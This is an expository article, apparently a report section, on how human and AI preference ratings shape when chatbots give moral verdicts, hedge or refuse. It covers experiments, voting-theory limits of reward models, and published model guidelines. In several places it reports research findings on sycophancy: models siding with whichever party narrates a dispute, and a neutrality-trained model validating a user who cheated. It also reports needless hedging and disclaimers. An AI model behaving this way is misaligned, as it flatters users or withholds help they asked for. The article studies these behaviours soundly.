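Training can amplify raters' narrow lean towards one verdict, just as it can amplify a preference for disclaimers. The model could then consistently give a one-word answer that looks firmer than it is, because users can't tell that raters were split nearly in half.

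Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much results depend on which answers are allowed. They asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In one version, the models had to choose one of the two values, so every answer counted as a preference. In the other, they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

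The forced choices did carry some information. Mahajan and colleagues also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas and ranked the values that these choices implied. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.2 with the ranking from the abstract comparisons when every comparison forced a choice. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model be neutral about abstract values and used only its remaining choices. The preferences it gave when it could have stayed neutral therefore matched its choices in the dilemmas better than its forced preferences did.

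When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the models differed widely. Llama models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave a neutral answer in nearly every case. The correlation for many models fell to about zero or below, partly because few choices remained to rank.

Models' judgments of everyday conflicts also depend on the format of the prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave 1,200 versions of these posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B in several formats. When the prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the post, they did so in 9.2% of cases, and 21.0% of their replies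 contained no verdict. When the prompt asked for the explanation first, only 0.2% of replies lacked a verdict.

Without instructions, the models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. The difference may be smaller than reported, because another model sorted these free replies into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the narrator was to blame. The large drop in blame is therefore more reliable than the exact share of replies without a verdict.

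Language models' answers to moral dilemmas can change with formatting that seems morally irrelevant. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### Fewer coin flips than people

Other models gave firm answers even when they could avoid choosing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the kind of choice between two kidney patients that earlier researchers had given to people. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it in a noticeable share of cases, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was undecided more often than the other models, but still far less often than people.

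The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of not choosing, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The models still rarely expressed indecision, whether the reason offered was a tie or missing facts.

In the version without a coin flip, the models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of human responses went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. This compares many people with repeated answers from a single model, so it doesn't show that a typical person is less consistent. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the comparison still matters because a single deployed model may advise everyone. Patients who would have heard a range of opinions from human advisers would keep hearing the same one.

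These results seem to conflict with the high rates of neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues found, but the studies used different tasks and different models. "Depends" is a natural reply to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy in general, and less natural when two described patients need one kidney. Together, the studies suggest that a model's rate of indecision on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another.

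Dickerson and colleagues also showed that example answers can teach indecision without any ratings. They trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people, who could choose one of two patients or a coin flip. None of the models expressed indecision before this training, and all did so fairly often afterwards. But more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

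Some of these errors were unavoidable. The prompts described the patients but not the participant, so a model could not predict that one person would hesitate over a pair that another found easy. Still, the experiment shows how a chatbot could learn to say "it depends" about as often as it should, but on the wrong questions.

### When rewording changes the verdict

Suppose the daughter asks, "Should I tell my mother that her husband is dead?" and the chatbot says no. If she asks instead, "Should I keep it from her?" and the chatbot says no again, it has given her opposite advice.

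*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of bias in models' moral advice, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question in a logically equivalent way could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. The models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. Both biases appeared again when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

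Raters could have unintentionally encouraged this bias toward answering "no". "No" often sounds more careful, especially when the question is whether to do something risky. A rater sees only one wording of the question, so she can't notice that the chatbot would also have said no to the opposite question. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

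In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Meta's chatbot version had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from something in the chatbot training rather than from further training in general. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

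That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because Meta's chatbot training also included example answers. Testing the model after the examples and again after the ratings would show which stage introduced the bias. Cheung and colleagues also tested only one family of models this way, and all the models they used are now old.

Agreement with the user is a stronger alternative explanation for sudden opinions than for disclaimers or evasive balance, because people who ask about a dispute usually tell their own side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from each party's point of view. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 62.9% of pairs, so their verdict often depended on who was asking.

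Models blamed the narrator slightly more often when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a post, so they don't simply repeat the user's view. In one case, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody at first, but three blamed him after he insisted that he had done nothing wrong. Telling the story from someone's point of view apparently earns that person more sympathy than a claim of innocence does.

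Ratings may not reward agreement on such questions either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a large open preference dataset. When only one of two answers agreed with a user's claim, that answer won 87.3% of the time if the claim was true, 10.6% if it was false, and 49.6% of 822 comparisons if nobody could verify it. Unverifiable claims are the closest category to moral opinions, so a reward model trained on those pairs would get little signal to favour agreement on moral questions. Other data may be different, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rated chatbots that sided with them as better and trusted them more.

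Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model about the same dispute from each party's point of view, using two wordings for each so that the same advice requires a "yes" in one and a "no" in the other. Advice that changes with the narrator suggests that the model is agreeing with whoever is asking, while a "no" in every version suggests the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. If the advice stays the same in all four versions but disappears when the model may answer "Depends", the yes-or-no format produced the verdict.

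### Experiments that change the labels

Most evidence so far shows that a behaviour exists or that it appears after some stage of training. To show that ratings cause it, researchers need to change the labels, retrain the model and measure its answers. Relabelling Chatbot Arena pairs changed how a reward model scored refusals, but nobody trained a chatbot on the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to the experiment that is needed. They wanted to stop models from siding with users too readily, so they compared several ways of labelling answers. For one comparison, they sampled ten answers to each prompt from Qwen3-8B, half of them with an added instruction to be neutral. An AI rater then sorted the answers, and neutral answers counted as better than all others. After training the model on these labels for three rounds, they tested it on 1,000 new requests for advice and 1,000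 new statements describing harmful behaviour.

The main method used different labels. The model identified the people a situation affected and judged whether each could accept an answer. Answers that everyone could accept counted as better than answers that anyone rejected. In a third version, the model just picked the answer it preferred.

In this table, an answer takes an explicit stance if it openly endorsed or criticised what the user had done. Answers that endorsed it only by implication count as neither neutral nor explicit.

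| Answers that the labels favoured | Advice: neutral | Advice: explicit stance | Harmful behaviour: neutral | Harmful behaviour: explicit stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 3.9% | 11.5% | 32.6% | 15.7% |
| Neutral ones | 45.4% | 7.8% | 96.1% | 0.6% |
| Those the model itself preferred | Not reported | About 17% | Not reported | About 20% |
| Those acceptable to everyone affected | 5.6% | 28.2% | 10.0% | 85.5% |

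The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the researchers changed only how the model labelled pairs of answers during training. That change raised the share of explicit stances on harmful behaviour from about 20% to 85.5%. The row for neutral labels shows the opposite effect, so labels can make a chatbot much more or much less willing to judge what a user has done.

In response to statements about harmful behaviour, the model trained to be neutral also accepted users' framing and validated their emotions far more often than the model trained on the judgements of those affected. When one user wrote that he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the neutral model told him that his feelings were valid and didn't discuss what he had done. This was a side effect of the training, because the AI rater had checked only whether an answer took a position, so sympathetic answers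 that took no position passed. Human raters who reward neutrality could make the same mistake.

These results show that labels can produce evasive answers, but not that ordinary ratings do. The labels that favoured neutrality came from AI raters and were unanimous, whereas human raters disagree. Half the candidate answers had been written to be neutral. The researchers measured whether an answer took a stance, but didn't count disclaimers or surveys of opposing views. An 8-billion-parameter model may also respond to such training more strongly than a larger one.

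A direct test would train two copies of the same model on moral questions with real, divided labels, one with the original labels and the other with every label swapped. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses this design for a trivial trait, a model's favourite animal. With direct training on preference pairs, the score for lions, measured against a control model, was 96% with the normal labels and 4% with the swapped ones. For pandas, the scores were 44% and 28%, so swapping labels doesn't always have a large effect.

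If ratings cause disclaimers, the two copies should differ in how often they add one to the dementia question. If both copies and the starting model add one equally often, the habit more likely comes from the example answers. A third copy, trained on the same pairs but with the majority's choice recorded as unanimous, would show whether disagreement among raters matters. Researchers would also need to ask all three copies whether slavery was wrong, to see whether a habit learned on disputed questions had spread to a settled one.

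## Whether pooled ratings can contain a consistent boundary

A boundary is a rule for deciding which moral questions should get a verdict and which should get a survey of views. Many people would accept a verdict on slavery and a survey on abortion, but would disagree about the dementia question. Ordinary preference data contain no written rule of this kind, so developers who rely on ratings have to hope that thousands of labels imply one and that a reward model can learn it.

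### Four conditions

A consistent boundary meets four conditions:

- **Repetition:** the same question gets the same kind of answer every time.
- **Rewording:** a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone doesn't change the kind of answer.
- **Mirroring:** two versions of an issue that differ only in whose side they favour get the same kind of answer.
- **Reasons:** questions that differ in a relevant way get different kinds of answer, for a reason that someone can state.

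| Condition | Dementia question | Abortion | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Two daughters who send the same message both get a qualified verdict, or both get a survey | A user who asks again next week gets a survey again | Every user gets a verdict |
| Rewording | "Is it wrong to say he's at work?" and "Would I be wrong to say he's at work?" | "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should the law allow abortion?" | "Was slavery wrong?" and "Was it wrong to keep slaves?" |
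| Mirroring | "My sister wants to lie to our mother. Is she wrong?" and "My sister wants to tell our mother the truth. Is she wrong?" | "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should abortion be banned?" | Slavery in the user's own country and in a rival country |
| Reasons | A verdict, because the daughter has to act today | A survey, because informed people still disagree | A verdict, because no serious moral doubt remains |

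The conditions concern the kind of answer a chatbot gives, not its content. A chatbot that says "no" to both questions about the sister contradicts itself about lying, but its answers are the same kind, since both are verdicts. Consistent answers can still be bad. A chatbot that surveyed the positions on every question would meet the first three conditions, and only the reasons condition would count against its survey on slavery.

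### The argument that ratings can't supply a boundary

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A consistent boundary has to settle which kind of answer is better for each moral question. | A boundary may be graded, so that answers commit themselves more as a question becomes more settled. |
| Raters disagree about which kind is better, and carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement. | People who disagree may still approve of the same answer. |
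| For some combinations of raters, every method of pooling rankings that counts raters equally will produce a contradiction, overrule a unanimous preference, or let a third answer decide between two others. | Such combinations may be rare. |
| Training a reward model is a method of pooling rankings. | A reward model gives each answer a score, and scores can't contradict each other. |

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that developers have no guarantee of getting a consistent boundary from pooled ratings. Its conclusion that pooled ratings can't supply one is too strong, because a particular set of ratings might still contain one. How much the argument matters therefore depends on how often pooled ratings lack a consistent boundary.

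The premise about disagreement has reasonable support, since Zhang and colleagues found that taste explained most of the pairs that divided raters in two general datasets. The premise about pooling rests on mathematical results, which two examples illustrate.

### A majority that goes in a circle

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described the best-known failure of majority voting. Suppose three equal groups of raters compare a verdict, a survey and a refusal on the dementia question.

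| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as much help as possible | Verdict | Survey | Refusal |
| Thinks chatbots shouldn't judge | Survey | Refusal | Verdict |
| Would send the daughter to a doctor, but dislikes fence-sitting | Refusal | Verdict | Survey |

Two thirds of the raters prefer the verdict to the survey, two thirds prefer the survey to the refusal, and two thirds prefer the refusal to the verdict. Every rater has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of the raters would have preferred another.

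A Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, because each wins two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one third with the other. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one. Training on equal scores also doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each answer, so if the starting model gave a survey 80% of the time, the trained one will too.

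This assumes that raters compare all three pairs equally often. If the dataset has no comparisons between verdicts and refusals, the reward model puts the verdict 0.69 above the survey and the survey 0.69 above the refusal. It therefore predicts that the verdict would beat the refusal 80% of the time, but the verdict would actually lose two to one. If the dataset lacks comparisons between verdicts and surveys instead, the survey comes first and the verdict last. Two moral questions could therefore end up on opposite sides of the boundary without good reason, because developers happened to collect different pairs, even though each rater ranks the answers the same way for both questions.

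Refusal, survey and verdict form a rough scale from least to most commitment, and the last group in the table is unusual because it prefers both ends to the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if every rater has a favourite point on such a scale and likes answers less the further they lie from it on either side. But a few exceptions can be enough to produce a cycle. If the first two groups each make up 49% of raters and the last makes up 2%, there is still a cycle, with two of its three majorities at 51%. A Bradley-Terry model would then score the survey highest, because it beats the refusal 98% of the time and almost ties with the verdict.

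### A majority without a reason

Pooling can also fail when raters choose between only two answers. Suppose all raters agree that a verdict is right only if the matter is settled and a verdict would help, but they disagree about whether the dementia question meets these requirements.

| Raters | Is the matter settled? | Would a verdict help? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Verdict |
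| One third | Yes | No | Survey |
| One third | No | Yes | Survey |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Survey |

Most raters think the matter is settled, and most think a verdict would help. The chatbot should therefore give a verdict under the rule that all the raters accept, but two thirds of them choose the survey.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. A majority of the judges can accept each point while a majority finds her not liable. Legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986, and Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed it mathematically in 2002.

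List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of opinions from each person, count everyone equally, and decide every statement in the same way, using only people's opinions on that statement. No such method always gives complete and consistent pooled judgements when the statements are linked as they are here.

The dilemma is a bigger problem for a consistent boundary than the cycle is, because it gives developers a clear winner but no reason for it that most raters accept. Two thirds of raters would disagree if developers justified the result by saying that the matter is unsettled, and two thirds would also disagree if they said that a verdict wouldn't help.

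The dilemma can also produce opposite kinds of answer to similar questions. On another question, the same two thirds of raters might accept both requirements, and the verdict would win two to one. Both questions would have equally large majorities agreeing that the matter is settled and that a verdict would help. The results would differ only because of how far those majorities overlap, which is a fact about the raters rather than the questions.

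The dilemma cannot arise when the shares of raters who accept the two requirements add up to more than 150%, because over half of the raters must then accept both, and the verdict wins a majority. On slavery, nearly everyone would accept both. The dilemma can therefore arise only on questions that divide raters more, where developers most need guidance.

Preference labels don't record reasons, so nobody can tell from them how often the dilemma occurs. Developers could ask raters about each requirement separately and use the majority view on each one to decide whether the chatbot should hedge or answer directly. The chatbot's answers would then have reasons behind them, but it would sometimes give an answer that most raters had voted against.

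### Which results apply to reward models

The economist Kenneth Arrow generalised Condorcet's problem in 1951. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) lists the conditions in his theorem. Applied to ratings, they are:

- The method gives a ranking of the answers for every possible combination of raters' rankings.
- If every rater prefers one answer to another, so does the pooled ranking.
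- The pooled order of two answers depends only on how raters rank those two.
- No single rater always decides the outcome.

With three or more answers, no method meets all four conditions. Comparing answers pair by pair and following the majority meets the last three but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

A reward model always produces a ranking, because numerical scores can't form a cycle, so it must break one of the other conditions. If it can give each answer any score, its ranking follows the Borda count, which breaks the condition about third answers. The balance between a permissive verdict and a survey could therefore shift with the number of condemning verdicts in the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that standard training can also rank another answer above one that a majority of raters prefers to every alternative.

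Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings. Noisy labels partly reflect how strongly raters feel, so a third answer can sometimes provide relevant evidence. But this evidence is hard to separate from the effect of which answers developers happened to sample.

List and Pettit's theorem applies if developers collect separate yes-or-no judgements on several linked requirements and take the majority on each. It doesn't apply directly to ordinary preference pairs, because raters state only a conclusion and the reward model never pools their reasons.

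Reward models have a further problem that voting methods don't, because they have to score answers to every prompt with the same internal weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, much like a reward model in which developers train only the last layer. It tests these models against two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if all raters prefer one answer to another, the model scores the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the model can express that ranking, the model returns it.

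Bradley-Terry training can produce a model that reverses the order of two answers even when all raters agree on it. The proof uses six answers, including two near-duplicates that the model puts in the wrong order. This happens because training sets the model's weights mainly to separate other answers, on which raters disagree.

Pooling ratings could shift the boundary between questions that get a survey and questions that get a verdict. Suppose a crude reward model has one adjustable number, a bonus for surveys, and developers fit it to the same number of labels on each of ten moral questions. On nine contested questions, 60% of raters prefer the survey. On slavery, everyone prefers the verdict. The survey wins 54% of all comparisons, so the bonus is positive, and the model scores a survey on slavery above a verdict even though every rater preferred the verdict. Real reward models also use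 the prompt and could learn that slavery is different, but only if their features distinguish it well enough from the contested questions.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the same failures in real data. In each trial, they drew 500 sets of rankings at random from the 2,710 in the Habermas Machine dataset. Each set contained five people's rankings of four AI-written statements on a topic for public deliberation. On average, a linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Fitting the weights to the same features by another method reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. The features could therefore have represented nearly all of the majority preferences, and most of the reversals came from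 the training method. Both methods appear to have been scored on the comparisons used to fit them, so the figures don't show how well either method would work on new statements. Developers also usually train far more of a reward model than its last layer.

A reward model that could assign any score to any answer would never reverse a unanimous preference, but it couldn't reproduce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle, and that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows if raters draw their rankings at random from a standard statistical model. With three raters, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly in inverse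 proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers would cut it to about a tenth.

This is less of a problem for a boundary than it sounds. The theorem is about very large numbers of answers, while a boundary concerns three or four kinds of answer. A cycle among three wordings of the same survey is enough to make the majorities impossible to reproduce, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbot should give a survey.

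Developers could also give up scores. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that models of a certain type, which are easy to fit because the fitting problem has no false peaks, can never represent a cycle. Models that can represent one are harder to fit. One alternative for chatbots, Nash learning from human feedback, learns how often each answer beats each other answer and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible against its toughest rival.

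If one kind of answer beats all the others, this method settles on it. In the cycle above, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it gives the verdict, the survey and the refusal a third of the time each. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, see an advantage in such mixtures because they preserve a disagreement that the ratings don't resolve. But the mixtures break the repetition condition, since if three daughters sent the same question, one might get a verdict, another a survey and the third a refusal.

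### How often cycles occur

In theory, cycles among three answers are uncommon but don't disappear with more raters. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a formula for the chance of a cycle when each rater picks one of the six possible rankings at random, which comes to about 9% with a very large number of raters. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance at one in sixteen if every division of the raters among the six rankings is equally likely.

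*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the chance of a cycle approaches its maximum when every comparison is nearly tied. If each of the three comparisons were an independent coin toss, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, a chance of 25%. Pooled majorities are therefore least reliable on questions near the boundary, where raters are evenly split between kinds of answer.

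Most measurements of real preferences concern matters of taste. *TASTE* (2026) collected professional designers' rankings of AI-generated designs and compared them with three older datasets. In every case, five people ranked four options.

| What people ranked | Share of rankings with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Graphic designs, on nine criteria | 6% to 15% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
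| AI-generated images, for quality | 6.0% |
| Random rankings, for comparison | 21.1% |

The low cycle rates don't rule out factions, although *TASTE* interprets them as evidence that raters share a weak common ranking instead. Two firm factions with opposite rankings would never produce a cycle, because the larger one would win every comparison. A moral question that splits raters into two camps could therefore produce no cycles despite a great deal of disagreement. Panels of five also produce some cycles by chance, many of which would average out in larger panels.

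Results are similar when there are more options. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the sets of rankings studied had an option that beat every other option head to head, and earlier research had found such winners even more often. When there was one, the Borda count and other common voting methods usually chose it. But only 37% of the sets of city rankings had such a winner, and much of the data came from sources such as races and music charts, not from people voting. Only 1.3% of the sets of rankings fitted a single scale of the kind Black described, so the general absence of cycles must have other causes.

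*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found a clear winner in votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection. The nearest evidence for choices with moral stakes comes from language models. Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study found that the same type of patient beat every other type for all nine models.

Nobody seems to have measured cycles among verdicts, surveys and refusals. The ratings already described make them unlikely, because a cycle requires most raters to prefer a refusal to a verdict or to a survey, and refusals mostly lost in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena.

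Conflicting criteria are a more plausible source of cycles than conflicting raters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on which language model was best, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test. It searched every group of three measures, so it had many chances to find one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from real ratings by judging one pair of answers on honesty, the next on helpfulness, and so on. Because these cycles were built deliberately, they don't show how often a rater would create one. But a rater who judges surveys against refusals on helpfulness, and verdicts against surveys on fairness, is switching criteria in much the same way.

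AI raters can produce cycles on their own. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between two names, cities or numbers in 50 different wordings and counted each wording as a vote. Removing every cycle from the majority choices would have meant discarding 7% of the comparisons for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. With the two least consistent wordings, the figure for names was about 28%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles can arise when a model mixes several coherent rankings. An AI rater that favours directness under one wording and balance under another would fail the rewording condition for the same reason.

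### Answers that most people accept

People also accept the same answer more often than the argument implies. On PARETO's contested issues, supporters and opponents of a policy usually rated the balanced answers well. Pooling may work reasonably well on such issues because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda count tends to favour answers that few people strongly object to. It would often select an overview of the different positions on abortion and a direct answer that slavery is wrong, which is roughly the boundary that many people want.

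Approval could even supply the missing reason for the boundary. Developers might have a model survey the different views when people on both sides approve of that answer, and give a verdict when nearly everyone approves of the same one. They could explain this rule and apply it the same way to mirrored questions. But they would need to know each rater's own view of the issue and which answers she finds acceptable, and anonymous preference pairs don't include that information.

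Choosing a single winner can also make a boundary look sharper than people's opinions are, because it can turn a small or accidental advantage into a clear preference. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, when only the most accepted answer to each prompt counted, the answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. When every answer that most participants accepted counted, the figures were 79, 80 and 73. Each prompt had only three participants, so ties must have been common, and A's lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke them.

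Most people might well accept either a good survey or a good qualified verdict on the dementia question. If so, it matters less which side of the boundary the question falls on. It would still matter that the chatbot treated similar questions alike, and nearly tied ratings do little to help it do that.

### A graded boundary

A boundary can be gradual. Questions could range from settled to wide open, and a chatbot could answer more or less firmly depending on where each one falls. Reward scores seem well suited to this. The verdict might score far above the survey on slavery, slightly above it on the dementia question, and below it on abortion. Small errors in the ratings would then shift a score a little without moving a question from one category to another.

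Training can turn this gradation into a nearly sharp boundary. Suppose raters prefer the verdict over the hedged answer 55% of the time on one personal dilemma and 45% of the time on a similar one. The two answers' scores then differ by 0.2 on each dilemma, favoring the verdict on the first and the hedged answer on the second. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, it will end up giving a verdict 88% of the time on the first dilemma and 12% of the time on the second.

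With $\beta=1$, the chatbot would give a verdict 55% and 45% of the time, as often as raters preferred one. This would preserve the gradation in the ratings but break the repetition condition, since a daughter would have a nearly even chance of getting either kind of answer. She needs the answer itself to reflect the gradation. On a less settled question, the chatbot could give a verdict with more conditions attached, or a survey that says which way the reasons seem to lean. A reward model can learn to prefer such intermediate answers only if raters have seen them, so developers would have to include them among the candidates instead of asking raters to choose between a survey and a flat verdict.

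## Whether a written rule settles what raters do not

Developers can write down when a chatbot should give a moral verdict, rather than rely on ratings to imply a rule. AI raters can then judge answers against the text, or the chatbot can learn from example answers that follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such texts, which give fairly clear guidance on slavery and abortion but less on the dementia question. AI raters given the same text often disagree about whether an answer complies with it.

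### Two companies' texts

Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company uses it directly in training, including to create synthetic data and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Several instructions in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* concern moral opinions:

- On political and social topics, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public don't.
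- Where people lack empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives.
- It should share its "genuine assessments of hard moral dilemmas".
- It may decline to reveal an opinion, but it should not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. Anthropic calls this epistemic cowardice and considers it a breach of honesty.

Unlike a preference label, these instructions distinguish between reasons for hedging. The first concerns Claude's role, and the second concerns disagreement among other people. Anthropic also wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, which covers hedging because of missing facts or moral doubt. A rater who follows the text could therefore accept "I'd rather not give my own view on abortion" and reject "It's complicated", although neither contains a verdict.

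OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version includes the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users can override both of these defaults. A weaker guideline is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI also encourages clear moral stances on some issues, so an objective point of view doesn't mean treating every moral question as open.

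The table shows what the two texts seem to imply for the three test questions.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| "Was slavery wrong?" | A verdict, because moral consensus isn't lacking | A verdict, if slavery is one of the issues that call for a clear moral stance |
| "Should abortion be legal?" | A survey by default | A survey by default |
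| "Is it wrong to tell my mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at work?" | Probably a qualified verdict, because this is a hard moral dilemma | Unclear: an objective point of view suggests a survey, and the guideline on assumptions suggests a question or a conditional answer |

Anthropic also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Taken alone, this instruction favours giving the daughter a survey, but she has asked for a judgement, so giving one is hardly promotion. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some of their mothers would forget the news within minutes, while others would remember it and later discover the lie. A flat verdict would therefore give some of the daughters bad advice. A verdict conditional on whether the mother will remember the news would help most of them, whereas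 a survey would give them no advice.

Anthropic's rule that Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, does not settle whether the daughter may lie. The rule applies only to Claude's own statements. An AI rater that missed this distinction might mark down every answer that permits the lie.

On abortion, how the rule applies depends largely on the word "unsolicited". Someone who asks "What do you think about abortion?" has clearly solicited an opinion, and the constitution permits Claude either to give one or to decline. Companies that build products on Claude can also turn off its default of balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice, so the limits a user encounters may have been set by a company she has never heard of.

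The constitution leaves such cases open partly by design. Anthropic accepts that strict rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. It also worries that a chatbot taught a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when people discuss their emotions, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule requiring a disclaimer before every moral opinion could plausibly have the same effect. However, relying on judgement gives developers less assurance that similar questions will get the same kind of answer.

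Anthropic has a more precise standard for political topics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Developers can check this by comparing Claude's answers to mirrored questions, but they must first decide which questions are political and have opposing views that deserve equal treatment.

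### Training a character from written traits

Developers can also describe the kind of character a chatbot should have and train it to behave accordingly. Companies have not disclosed all the details of this character training, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version. They gave three small models 11 different characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity. The training had six steps:

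1. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous one, for instance, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. They wrote several prompts that would bring out each trait, had a language model produce more, and added a set of general prompts.
3. A teacher model read the traits and answered the prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without seeing the traits. In every pair, the teacher's answer counted as the preferred one.
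4. They trained the model directly on these preference pairs.
5. The resulting model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character, in response to ten prompts such as a request for a biography of itself. It also held 2,000 conversations with itself.
6. They fine-tuned the model on those 12,000 texts.

Anthropic's character training builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model ranks answers by a written principle. The open version has no ranking or voting, so no pair of answers can divide raters, and the person who writes the traits decides which kind of answer is preferred. If one of the traits were "I tell people what I think of their moral choices", the teacher's verdict would always be chosen over the other model's survey of views, even if most people preferred the survey.

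The training changed how the models expressed themselves. When asked where to buy steroids, versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to have different characters all declined to help, but one gently suggested healthier approaches and another joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change in manner rather than content.

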